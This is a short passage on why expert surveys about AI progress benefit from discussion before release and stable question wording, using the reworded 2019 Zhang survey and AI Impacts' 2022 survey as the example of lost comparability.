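Discussion is most worth the effort before a survey goes out. A dozen experts could argue about the questions for an afternoon, and the organisers could fix any that the experts misread. The answers would still go out of date, but the wording could stay the same for years, so the organisers could measure how answers change. Zhang and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2019 but reworded many of the questions, so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) does not treat their results as directly comparable. That left a six-year gap in the series, just before forecasts began to change quickly.
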